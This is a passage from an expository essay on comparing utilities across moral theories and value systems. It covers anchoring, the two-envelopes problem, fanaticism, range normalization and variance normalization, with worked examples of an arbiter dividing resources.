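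When a normalization rule is used as a device for agreement, there is no true comparison for it to match or override. It should be judged by whether it treats the parties evenly and gives them a basis for settling their dispute that they could reasonably accept. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention range voting, in which every voter scores the options on the same fixed scale. Hedden's argument doesn't threaten the use of normalization to reach agreement. However, more than one rule might meet these standards, so critics could object that any choice among them is arbitrary.

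### Choosing a method for the case at hand

*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) divides comparability into three components: compatible structures, a way to put the scales in common units, and compatible approaches to uncertainty. An arbiter can check these for each pair of value systems. Two systems may both have utilities that carry information about size but no way to relate their units. Even with a shared unit, they aren't comparable if one maximizes expectations while the other applies a 50% threshold.

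| What the arbiter finds | Methods open to her |
|---|---|
| Comparable: shared content fixes the unit | The weighted sum in that unit, or a normalization that she defends as a correction |
| Partly comparable: shared content limits the exchange rate | The weighted sum wherever every permitted rate gives the same answer, and a device for agreement elsewhere |
| Not comparable, but both systems measure differences | Range or variance normalization as a device for agreement, or a bargaining rule that needs no common unit |
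| Not comparable, and at least one system only ranks | A method based on rankings, such as the Borda count |
| One system has an absolute prohibition | A shared threshold if every system has one; otherwise rankings, or a large finite penalty with a risk of fanaticism |

Most real collections of value systems will be mixed. For these, Tarsney suggests first weighing theories within each comparability class, then using some other procedure between classes. An arbiter can adapt this by merging each class into a single system and then normalizing the merged systems against one another. A merged system's weight is the sum of its members' weights, and its utilities are the weighted average of its members' utilities. Merging also prevents a view from losing influence merely because its supporters have split between two slightly different versions of it.

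The order of these steps can change the result. Suppose the humans-only view, the all-sentient view and a view that cares only about preserving an old library each have one third of the weight. The arbiter can save ten humans, 80 animals or the library. The table gives the totals under range normalization, counting each third of the weight as 1.

| Option | Normalize all three views separately | Merge the two utilitarian views first |
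|---|---|---|
| Save ten humans | **1.25** | 1 |
| Save 80 animals | 1 | **2** |
| Save the library | 1 | 1 |

Normalizing the two utilitarian views separately ignores the fact that a human life is worth the same on both. Merging the two views preserves this fact, so the all-sentient view keeps its higher stakes and saving the animals is the preferred option.

Merging therefore favors high-stakes views within a class, and can favor fanatical ones. If the near-absolutist view about lying joins a class with utilitarianism, its enormous stakes determine the merged system's position on almost every lie. That position then also carries the utilitarians' weight when the arbiter compares the merged system with the other classes. To prevent this, the arbiter has to correct the scale inside the class before she merges.

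## Anchoring the scales on something both sides value

The most natural way to put two value systems on one scale is to find something both value and assign it the same utility in each. Suppose an arbiter chooses saving one human life. If saving a life adds 1 to the first system's utility and 20 to the second's, she divides all of the second system's utilities by 20, which determines how every other gain or loss compares across the two systems. The anchor has to be a difference between two outcomes (here, a life saved and a life lost) because a utility function has no natural zero.

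Anchoring works well for the humans-only and all-sentient forms of utilitarianism. They agree about everything that affects only humans, so any human benefit used as the anchor gives the same scaling factor. But many value systems agree that two things are good and disagree about their relative value. Each thing then gives a different factor, and the arbiter has to choose which to use.

### How the anchor can decide the winner

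Total and average utilitarians both want existing people to be better off, so an arbiter might anchor on one extra unit of wellbeing for one person. On the total view, this adds 1 to the value of any world. On the average view, it adds 1 divided by the size of the population, so she also has to specify the population size.

Suppose she names one, and then must decide whether to add a person with a wellbeing of 5 to a world of 8 billion people who each have 10. Total wellbeing rises by 5, and the average falls very slightly. The table shows how large that fall is once she puts the average view on the total view's scale.

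| Population at which she matches the views | Gain on the total view | Loss on the average view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0000000006 |
| 8 billion | 5 | about 5 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 5 | about 6 × 10⁹⁰ |

If a decision-maker matches the scales of the total and average views in a one-person world, the total view prevails even with a weight of one in a billion, but if she matches them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view prevails even with a weight of one in 10⁹⁰. Matching at the actual population looks less arbitrary, but then the scale changes with every birth, and she still has to decide whether past and future people count toward the population.

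*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, adds a third view, "exponential utilitarianism", to show how bad this can get. On this view, the value of a world is its average utility multiplied by two to the power of its population. For a world of 10,000 people, the multiplier is about 10³⁰¹⁰. Anyone who adds up the raw numbers will follow this view, even if their credence in it is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

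### The two-envelopes problem

An arbiter can run into the same trouble with two versions of a single theory. Suppose she gives equal weight to the view that a human counts as much as one chicken and the view that a human counts as much as a million chickens. She wants to know how much a human is worth on average.

| Anchor | Average value of a human | Average value of a chicken | Value of a human relative to a chicken |
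|---|---|---|---|
| A human is worth 1 on both views | 1 | 0.5000005 | about 2 to 1 |
| A chicken is worth 1 on both views | 500,000.5 | 1 | about 500,000 to 1 |

Suppose she can save either one human or a thousand chickens. She should save the chickens if the scales are anchored on the value of a human, but she should save the human if they are anchored on the value of a chicken, even though her opinions about humans and chickens are the same in both rows.

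Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about money. One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much as the other, and you are holding one of them. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times as much, so you should swap. But after you swap, the same reasoning implies that you should swap back.

Brian Tomasik's essay *Two-Envelopes Problem for Uncertainty about Brain-Size Valuation and Other Moral Questions* explains when the moral version of the two-envelopes problem has a solution. Suppose we measure pleasure by the firing of certain neurons. We know that a human's pleasure is 1, and we think that two elephants' combined pleasure is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected pleasure is 1.25, so we should favor them. This creates no paradox because we are uncertain about the elephants,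 and the unit stays the same whatever we find out.

Now suppose we know everything about elephants' brains but are unsure whether a brain's size affects how much its experiences matter. Two elephants count for half as much as one human on one view and twice as much on the other. If we set the human at 1 on both views, the elephants again average 1.25. But we could multiply all the utilities on the first view by 1,000 without changing anything it recommends, and then the human would average 500.5 and the elephants 251. Tomasik concludes that no scaling factor is the right one.

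He also gives an example in which the anchor determines whether a life was worth living. Jim has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, while a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks the reverse. If both put his happiness at 10, his suffering is −1 on the traditional view and −100 on the negative one, and with equal credence in the two views his life averages −40.5. If both put his suffering at −1, his happiness is 10 on the traditional view and 0.1 on the negative one, and the average is 4.05.

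One argument for anchoring on human experience is that it is the only kind we know at first hand. This could be enough for one person thinking about her own values, although an intelligent alien could use the same argument to anchor on alien experience. It is less help to an arbiter, who has to choose between parties with different starting points. Tomasik gives up on averaging and prefers to imagine each view as a faction that bargains with the others and gets some of the resources for its own projects.

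### When enormous stakes take over

Anchoring preserves differences in how much is at stake, which is its main advantage when the all-sentient view gets more influence because it counts more creatures. But anchoring places no limit on that influence.

In the standard problem, suppose that System A has 1% of the weight and System B has 99%. The arbiter now maximizes

0.01·k·x + 0.99·√(1−x)

This is the original problem with k/99 in place of k, so B keeps everything until k reaches 49.5. Above that, B's share is 99²/(4k²).

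| Factor k on A's utilities | A's share with 1% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 49.5 or less | 0% |
| 70 | about 50% |
| 99 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 99.75% |

At a factor of 1,000, A gets almost all the resources despite its tiny weight. The near-absolutist view about lying is a more extreme case, because a credence of 0.0001% in it was enough to forbid nearly every lie when the scales were anchored on the value of a life.

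MacAskill and colleagues consider what happens when the stakes are infinite. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which values each life at 1 and the lie at −0.01, so lying is better by 9.99. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lives also matter but lying is infinitely bad. Even weighted at 1%, the infinite loss outweighs everything else, so he must not lie. But Doug should presumably also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. With infinite stakes on both sides, he can't use the credence-weighted sum to choose.

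Doug could instead anchor on lying, treating a lie as equally bad on both theories. Saving a life then has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory, enough only to break ties between options with the same number of lies. Utilitarianism therefore determines the choice, and he should lie. With the same anchor, the near-absolutist view also loses its influence. If a life is worth 100 lies to the utilitarian, a one-in-a-million credence that lying is wrong barely weakens the case for the rescue.

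MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to anchor on lives, but they aren't certain, so they suggest that Doug divide his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one for each anchor. In their example, the rescue is worth 99 lies on the version anchored on lying. Doug should therefore lie if his credence in that version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%.

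Most people would want this answer, but dividing credence between anchors doesn't seem to fix the problem, because a credence of 0.01% now decides the outcome instead of a credence of 1%. The anchor that makes the stakes largest determines the decision, and in Doug's case that anchor happens to favor common sense.

Changing the anchor doesn't help in some cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who thinks that species doesn't matter morally but is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. She then reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. That is over a billion for every human, though the paper gives a higher ratio, of 11 or 12 orders of magnitude. Her credence that insects are sentient is tiny, but not small enough to offset their numbers, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing insect suffering. She has no second anchor to switch to, because her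 doubt is about what insects are like, and the value of suffering is the same whether they are sentient or not.

### What counts as fanaticism

These cases seem to have something in common, but it is not obvious how to define it. Sometimes a view with little weight ought to decide the outcome. For example, if two theories are exactly opposed and each has nearly half the credence, it is reasonable for a third theory with 1% to break the tie.

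*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition that allows for this. A group of theories is *dominant* if the combined ranking of the options is the same as the ranking from that group alone, while the remaining theories on their own would produce a different one. A rule for combining theories is fanatical at a threshold t, between 0 and 50%, if for any collection of theories and any set of options, it is always possible to add theories with a total credence of at most t that become dominant. A tiebreaker does not make a rule fanatical on this definition, because it dominates only when the other theories happen to be balanced.

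Szabo and colleagues call a rule Pascalian if it is fanatical at every threshold, however small, after Pascal's wager that even a small chance of heaven outweighs every earthly good. They prove that maximizing the credence-weighted sum is Pascalian. So is *maximin*, which ranks each option by the lowest score any theory gives it and ignores credences.

They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, under which going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. It has 1% credence in a theory with a very strong duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, under which going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for left and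 −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

Szabo and colleagues borrow two methods that statisticians use to keep one extreme measurement from distorting an average. To calculate a *trimmed mean*, the arbiter sorts the theories by how highly they rate an option. She drops theories from the bottom until dropping another would remove more than a fixed share of the credence, say 10%, does the same at the top, and takes the weighted sum of the remaining ratings. The robot drops the 1% theory and goes left. To use the *median*, she scores each option at the middle rating, with no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below. The robot also goes left under this rule.

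The trimmed mean is fanatical at any threshold above the share it trims, but not at or below it. The median is not fanatical at all, but once a single theory has more than half the credence, it ignores every other theory, whatever is at stake. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may seem a serious drawback, and they think a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise.

When an arbiter divides resources, trimming protects System B from System A only if A's weight is at or below an arbitrary cutoff. Suppose that k is 1,000 in the standard problem and the arbiter trims 10%. If A has exactly 10% of the weight, she drops A, and B gets everything. If A has 11%, she drops nothing, and A gets 99.998%.

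Both rules also need more from the anchor than a weighted sum does. Suppose the arbiter has equal credence in three theories, which rate one option at 0, 5 and 6 respectively, and another at 4, 0 and 7. The medians are 5 and 4, so she picks the first option. If she adds 5 to both of the first theory's ratings, that theory's preferences don't change, but the medians become 5 and 7 and she picks the second option. An anchor that fixes only the unit is therefore not enough. She also has to find a common zero, which Szabo and colleagues assume exists.

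### The cost of avoiding fanaticism

Fanaticism may not always be a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that someone who is almost certain of consequentialism might still reasonably refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because killing would be so terrible if consequentialism were false. A rule that ignores small credences would prevent this caution as well as Heiyau's insect campaign.

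They also cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism will be "timid". Under a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for even a slight drop in its probability. Suppose you could trade one certain good year of life for a 99% chance of a hundred good years, then keep making the same kind of trade, each time losing 1% of the remaining probability and multiplying the prize by a hundred. Each trade looks very attractive, but after 2,000 of them, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 500 million. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves you better off, then this minuscule chance is better than the certain year, which is a fanatical conclusion. To avoid it, you have to turn down one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements always leaves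 you better off.

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson lists further problems with rejecting fanaticism and concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than any of them. For example, someone who rejects it must either judge structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. The jump from nothing to 99.998% in the standard problem is a similar sensitivity, to weights instead of probabilities.

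These arguments matter most when weights are credences. A 1% credence in a theory is something like a 1% chance that its stakes are real, so refusing to act on it may well be timid. But if A's weight is 1% because 1% of the population holds it, nobody is gambling on whether A is true. The arbiter can then limit A's share on grounds of fairness, and Beckstead's chain of trades is no argument against doing so.

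MacAskill and colleagues respond to fanaticism mainly by pointing out that it also arises under uncertainty about ordinary facts. They expect that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. A standard proposal for ordinary decisions is to cap a person's utility, so that no prize is large enough to justify an absurd gamble. A person can perhaps cap her own utilities, but she can't impose a cap on total utilitarianism, which is linear by definition. If she has any credence in a theory without a cap, that theory can still dominate her decisions.

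*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* extends this argument to people who think there are no moral facts. Someone unsure whether she cares about a thing enormously or only up to a point should, on average, care about it a great deal. But to take that average, she needs a common unit for her two possible sets of concerns. This is the two-envelopes problem again, and with a different anchor, the view that she cares only up to a point could have more at stake.

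An arbiter could also limit the influence of high stakes through the choice of normalization. Range normalization gives an absolutist view the same distance between best and worst as any other view. According to Baker, normalizations of this type avoid fanaticism only by making the decision insensitive to real differences in stakes. The Nash rule needs no common unit, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it more resistant to fanaticism than the weighted sum, though not immune.

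### Anchoring on the resource itself

An arbiter dividing resources could use the resources themselves as the anchor. Every value system has some use for resources, so she could give one more unit the same value in every system. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Paul Christiano suggested doing this with money, so that an extra dollar has the same value on every theory. He argued that most real decisions involve small changes, and that the method avoids basing a scale on remote possibilities such as the best and worst outcomes imaginable. Some theories have no use for dollars, and their utilities would have to be multiplied by an enormous factor to match the rest. To reduce this problem, he proposed using a broad basket of goods, "a small sliver of everything you own".

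He later noticed a sign error. He had reasoned as if a theory loses influence as it gets more resources, when it actually gains influence. With diminishing returns, a theory with few resources gets a lot of utility from the next dollar. To make that dollar worth the same to every theory, the arbiter has to shrink this theory's unit. The weighted sum then gives the theory even less, so its next dollar is worth even more, and she has to shrink its unit again.

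Two systems with logarithmic utilities and weights of 60% and 40% show how fast this happens. Each system's marginal utility is 1 divided by its current share, so multiplying each system's utility by its current share makes the marginal utilities equal. Each time the arbiter rescales, a system's new share is proportional to its weight times its current share.

| Times rescaled | System with 60% of the weight | System with 40% of the weight |
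|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The ratio between the shares grows by half at every step, and the smaller share shrinks toward zero. Other curves give the same pattern at different speeds. If both systems have the same η, each step multiplies the ratio of their shares by (60/40)^(1/η), which is 1.22 when η is 2 and 2.25 when η is 1/2. In the standard problem with 60% of the weight on A, each step leaves B with four ninths of what it had. If B starts with half the stock, its share falls to 22%, then 10%, then 4%.

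The arbiter can stop this by measuring the value of an extra unit once, at some fixed division, and never rescaling. But the division she chooses then acts as a second set of weights. With the two logarithmic systems, measuring at 50:50 leads to a 60:40 division, while measuring at 90:10 in favor of the system with more weight leads to 93:7. If the weights are equal and returns diminish for at least one system, the best division is the one where she measured. In the standard problem, measuring at an even split gives a k of 0.71 and leads to an even split, while measuring where B has a quarter gives a k of 1 and leads to B getting a quarter.

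A reply in the same discussion objected more generally that the value of one more dollar depends only on the slope of a utility function at a single point, so two almost identical functions can get very different scaling factors. A scale based on the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes uses more of the function.

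## Range normalization, which sets best and worst outcomes equal

Range normalization makes the distance from the worst option to the best the same for every value system. The arbiter usually runs each system's scale from 0 to 1, so that the utility of an option x becomes

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

The result doesn't depend on the original zero point or unit of each system's utilities. The arbiter then applies the weighted sum rule as before.

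The hedonist's and the freedom lover's utilities for the third galaxy already ran from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, but only for convenience. Range normalization treats the step from 0 to 1 as equally important for both people, so the mixed society wins.

Economists call this the zero-one rule, and it dates back at least to the mathematician John Isbell's work in 1959. In his 2000 book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories, the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". Under this principle, a person unsure which theory is correct should treat the best action available in a given situation as equally right on every theory, and the worst action as equally right on every theory. If a theory rates all the actions the same, she should treat them all as maximally right on that theory. In range voting, a voter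 normalizes her own range when she gives her favorite option the highest permitted score and her least favorite the lowest.

### Equal ranges in the standard problem

In the standard problem, each system's worst outcome is getting nothing, with a utility of 0, and its best is getting everything, with a utility of 1. The ranges are already equal, so k is 1. System A gets 75% of the resources and System B gets 25%.

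The split stays the same if the arbiter writes the shares as percentages, and B gets a quarter of the stock whatever its size. If there are 20 billion galaxies, B gets five billion, compared with just one galaxy when k was fixed at 1/2.

Suppose instead that B is easily satisfied, with a utility of y/(1+y) from y galaxies. Range normalization then gives B about 141,000 of the 20 billion galaxies, and each side gets 99.9993% of its maximum utility. The percentages in *Stratified Utopia* don't settle how to compare one side's loss with the other's. Range normalization assumes that losing 1% of maximum utility matters equally for both.

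Equal ranges still do not guarantee every system a share. In the original problem, when B holds everything, a small transfer to A raises A's normalized utility by twice as much as it lowers B's. A therefore gets nothing unless it has more than half B's weight, that is, more than a third of the total.

| A's weight | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% or less | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 44% | 56% |
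| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 89% | 11% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

High stakes no longer help A. With 1% of the weight, it gets nothing, however large the factor on its original utilities.

### Is any other comparison possible?

Defenders of the zero-one rule usually appeal to fairness, but Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, instead argues for it from the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world matches her preferences. On this view, a utility number only marks where an outcome stands in her ranking.

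Suppose Ira and Jill each get the worst outcome in their own rankings. Neither person's preferences are satisfied at all, so a claim that Jill's worst is lower than Ira's must rely on something other than preferences, such as how much she suffers. The same reasoning applies if both get their best outcomes. Hausman adds that Jill's preferences might change until they were identical to Ira's, while her welfare stayed the same. That would be impossible if her old worst outcome had been lower than his, because the change would have raised her welfare.

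For outcomes between the best and worst, Hausman thinks rankings alone are not enough. Counting the options above and below an outcome does not solve this, because how to count options is arbitrary, and there are infinitely many once gambles are included. Utilities help only if they have an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise every outcome is infinitely far from the top and the bottom. He concludes that if they have both limits, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare them.

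*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects this conclusion because there are other ways to put utilities on a common scale, such as equalizing their variance. Hausman could presumably reply that variance depends on how one counts the options, which he considers arbitrary. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, also argues that Hausman's case for the rule fails.

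Hausman himself doesn't recommend using the rule to compare welfare. The rule implies that people who are good at imagining bliss are worse off, because their actual lives are further from the top of their scales, and that those who are good at imagining misery are better off. He takes such results as evidence that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

His argument may still suit an arbiter who aims to give each party as much of what it wants as possible. It suits moral theories less well, because a theory's choice-worthiness measures the strength of reasons, and a wider theory may recognize more reasons. More is at stake on the all-sentient view than on the humans-only view, even though each view's best outcome fully satisfies it.

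### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Economists have also derived the zero-one rule from general principles, building on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and the arbiter's satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the arbiter never goes against a unanimous preference, then her ranking must match a weighted sum of the individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so she could give almost no weight to someone whose tastes she dislikes.

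Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, found axioms that single out the rule of putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adding them up. They started from Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice, which no acceptable rule can satisfy together. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the collective ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Their main change was to remove its requirement to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Measuring that strength requires comparison with other options, just as the hedonist's 0.6 for the mixed society came from a gamble between bliss and freedom.

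Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof from closely related axioms. Two of their axioms concern the arbiter's exchange rate between two people. This is how much of one person's chance of getting his best outcome instead of his worst she would give up to raise another person's chance by a small amount. The axioms are, in plain words:

- **Pareto:** if everyone thinks one option is at least as good as another, and someone thinks it is better, the arbiter prefers it.
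- **Separability:** the exchange rate between two people depends only on their preferences, and nobody else's.
- **Invariance:** some options are redundant, because everyone regards each of them as equivalent to some gamble over the remaining options. If people change their minds about which gambles these are, the exchange rates stay the same.
- **Anonymity:** the arbiter treats everyone symmetrically.

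Dhillon and Mertens use a very weak monotonicity condition and a continuity condition where Börgers and Choo use separability.

Börgers and Choo call separability the key axiom. Together with Pareto, it implies that the arbiter adds up zero-to-one utilities, each multiplied by a factor that depends only on that person's own preferences. The arbiter therefore can't give someone extra weight for having unusual preferences, as she might want to do to protect minorities. She can still give less weight to preferences she considers bad, or equalize variances instead of ranges.

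Invariance excludes both range and variance normalization, because it requires each person's scaling factor to stay the same whatever their preferences. It is therefore the most important axiom for an arbiter choosing between the two. Anonymity then makes the factors equal across people. An arbiter who drops anonymity can keep unequal weights based on credence or population, as long as they don't change with preferences.

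The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover two value systems dividing a stock of resources. Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a possible description of how a planner chooses, and don't claim that she ought to choose that way.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive relative utilitarianism by adding an openly moral principle to Harsanyi's conditions. If two people disagree about two options, their preferences are equally strong on the zero-to-one scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then the arbiter should be indifferent too. They acknowledge that measuring strength this way treats people as having equal capacities for wellbeing even if they don't. Like other appeals to fairness, the principle is easier to defend for people than for moral theories.

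### Sepielli's objections to Lockhart

Sepielli (2006), in his *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objects that more rightness can be at stake in a situation under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a small lie may hardly matter to a utilitarian and matter a great deal to a Kantian, but Lockhart's principle gives both theories the same range.

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, adds that the ranking of two actions can depend on which other actions are available. This effect can be large. Suppose the arbiter in the standard problem adds the option of a war that leaves both systems with no resources. B rates the war at 0, the same as getting nothing, but A rates it at −1. A's range is now 2, so range normalization halves its utilities and k falls from 1 to 0.5. A's share drops from 75% to zero,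 even though the arbiter was never going to choose the war.

Sepielli also objects that the principle can assign inconsistent values, and that it can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than some alternative series. To illustrate the second problem, suppose the hedonist has 51% of the weight and the freedom lover has 49%, and the arbiter must decide how to use two more galaxies. The table gives each person's utilities on his or her own scale.

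| Galaxy | Hedonist's gain from bliss over freedom | Freedom lover's gain from freedom over bliss | Arbiter's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with two possible uses | 1 | 10 | Bliss |
| Second, with a prison as a third possible use | 10 | 1 | Freedom |

In the first galaxy, equalizing the ranges leaves a 51% vote against a 49% vote, so the hedonist wins. In the second, suppose the hedonist rates the prison 90 units below freedom, while the freedom lover rates it the same as bliss. The hedonist's range is then 100, so her preference for bliss over freedom shrinks to a tenth of the scale, and freedom wins. Both people would have preferred the opposite arrangement, in which each would lose 1 unit in one galaxy and gain 10 in the other.

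These two results depend on rescaling for each new list of options, as Lockhart's principle requires. The arbiter could avoid them by keeping one scale for all her choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson finds a similar problem with sequences of choices in several other methods that avoid comparing theories directly, including variance normalization and the Borda count.

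Sepielli's last objection is that range normalization is arbitrary, since one could equalize the best and the average instead of the best and the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that if one theory exactly reverses another's utilities, the two should presumably have equal influence. Range normalization ensures this, while equalizing the best and the average generally does not.

Some theories also have no best or worst outcome. On total utilitarianism, adding more happy lives can always make a world better, so the theory's full range is infinite and the formula fails. This is a problem if an arbiter wants a single scale for every choice she might ever face. It isn't a problem if she measures only over divisions of a finite stock, because the best division for a utilitarian is then the one that gives utilitarianism everything.

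### Why a two-class view can win with almost no weight

Even a theory with a definite best and worst outcome can lose almost all its influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of Sophie (not the Sophie who reconsidered her special concern for her family). She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which no outcome can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. Her remaining 1% is in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying to him.

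If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives, and saving a family of four covers one five-billionth of it. On the absolutist theory, lying moves Sophie from permissible to forbidden, which is the whole range. Range normalization therefore makes one lie as bad as going from the best possible utilitarian world to the worst. With 1% credence in absolutism, she may lie only if it saves more than about 200 million people. Even with a credence of 0.000001%, the lie would have to save more than 200 people, so she could not lie to save her family from death.

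Sophie's absolutist theory won because range normalization shrank the utilitarian stakes, so it didn't need enormous stakes of its own. If the utilitarian limits were ten times as far apart, a 1% credence in absolutism would forbid any lie that saved fewer than about two billion people. The result depends on measuring the ranges over all possible outcomes. If Sophie equalized them over only her two options at the door, utilitarianism would win because she has 99% credence in it.

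The absolutist theory is a *two-class view*, which sorts options into permissible and forbidden, with little or no difference within each class. Any choice between a permissible and a forbidden option therefore spans the theory's full range. The utilitarian theory's best and worst outcomes are rare, and almost every real choice covers only a small part of its range.

Among 100 options, a two-class view might put 50 at 0 and 50 at 1, while a view with rare extremes might put one at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 within a hundredth of each other near the middle. If we pick two options at random, there is about a 50% chance that they differ by the full range on the two-class view, and a 96% chance that they differ by no more than a hundredth of the range on the other. When both happen and the views rank the two options differently, the two-class view can decide the choice with about a hundredth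 of the other view's weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues identify a definition of equal influence that leads to range normalization. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that rates every option the same. If "distance" means the largest difference on any single option, that nearest theory rates everything halfway between the original theory's best and worst ratings. The distance is therefore half the range, so giving theories equal influence means giving them equal ranges. The 98 options in the middle have no effect on this measure.

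When the options are divisions of resources, a view that needs a minimum amount can be a two-class view. Suppose a project is worthless with less than 90% of the stock and perfect with 90% or more, and that it competes with System A at equal weight. If the project gets 90%, it scores 1 and A scores 0.1, for a normalized total of 1.1. Giving the project any less produces a total of at most 1, so it gets its 90%, and it would get 99% if it needed that much.

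Views with modest extremes also gain influence, since stretching their values to the full range enlarges every difference between outcomes. Views lose influence if their scales include very good or very bad outcomes beyond the ones the arbiter is likely to choose. A utilitarian who thinks the future could contain astronomical numbers of happy lives has less influence over an ordinary decision than one who thinks it could contain only a few billion, even if they agree about everything at stake in that decision.

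## Variance normalization and other measures of spread

Range normalization uses only a system's best and worst utilities. An arbiter who wants every option to count can instead equalize the *spread* of each system's utilities, which is how far apart they typically are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose three ways to measure it:

- **Variance** is the average squared distance between an option's utility and the mean. Its square root is the *standard deviation*, so equalizing one also equalizes the other.
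- **Mean absolute deviation from the median**, or *median deviation* for short, is the average distance between an option's utility and the median utility.
- **Mean absolute difference**, or *mean difference*, is the average distance between the utilities of two options picked at random.

The arbiter divides each system's utilities by their standard deviation, median deviation or mean difference, and then applies the weighted sum rule. If a system rates every option the same, its spread is zero and she can't divide by it. She leaves its utilities unchanged, since they don't affect the choice.

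Suppose there are ten options, all counted equally. A two-class view puts five of them at 0 and five at 1. An outlier view puts eight at 0, one at +1 and one at −1. The last column shows the outlier view's range after normalizing, if the two-class view's range is 1.

| Measure | Two-class view | Outlier view | Outlier view's range after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.447 | 2.24 |
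| Mean difference | 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| Median deviation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 |

Suppose the two views have equal weight, and the arbiter must choose between the outlier view's favorite option, which the two-class view forbids, and an ordinary, permitted one. The outlier view has half its range at stake, and the two-class view has all of its range at stake. Under range normalization, the two-class view wins by 1 to 0.5. Under variance normalization, the outlier view wins by 1.12 to 1, and it wins by more under the other two measures.

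This partly corrects the problem with two-class views. In the earlier example with 100 options, a two-class view could decide a typical choice with about a hundredth of the other view's weight, but under variance normalization it needs about a fourteenth. The correction helps the Sophie who wants to lie to the murderer more when extreme utilitarian worlds are rarer among the options, because the utilitarian standard deviation is then smaller relative to the range and her family's lives count for more.

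### Measures that treat mirror images differently

Two older suggestions compare the mean with only one end of the scale. Sepielli's, known as *max-mean*, equalizes the distance from the best option to the average. The other comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who also objected in 1970 that range normalization was arbitrary. He wrote that one could give the worst option 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. When every system rates the same number of options, this equalizes the distance from the average to the worst, or *mean-min*.

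Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject max-mean and mean-min because both treat exactly opposite views unequally. Suppose one view puts nine options at 1 and a tenth at 0, and its opposite puts the nine at 0 and the tenth at 1. The distance from mean to maximum is 0.1 for the first view and 0.9 for the second, so max-mean makes the first view's unit count nine times as much. With more than 10% of the weight, the first view can stop the arbiter from choosing the tenth option. Mean-min has the opposite bias. Range, variance, median deviation and mean difference give the two views the same unit.

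In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong writes that max-mean is the method that most appeals to him. The mean is a system's expected utility if someone picks an option at random, and the maximum is its utility under its best option, so the difference measures how much it can gain over a random choice. He finds it less clear why the worst option should matter, and he worries that counting it invites extortion. But when two systems with equal weight have exactly opposite preferences, max-mean favors the one with a rare disaster to avoid over the one with a rare triumph to gain, and it is hard to see why it should.

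### How the standard problem comes out

To apply these methods to the standard problem, the arbiter has to decide how much weight to give each possible division. The simplest choice is to weight all divisions equally, as if A's share were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

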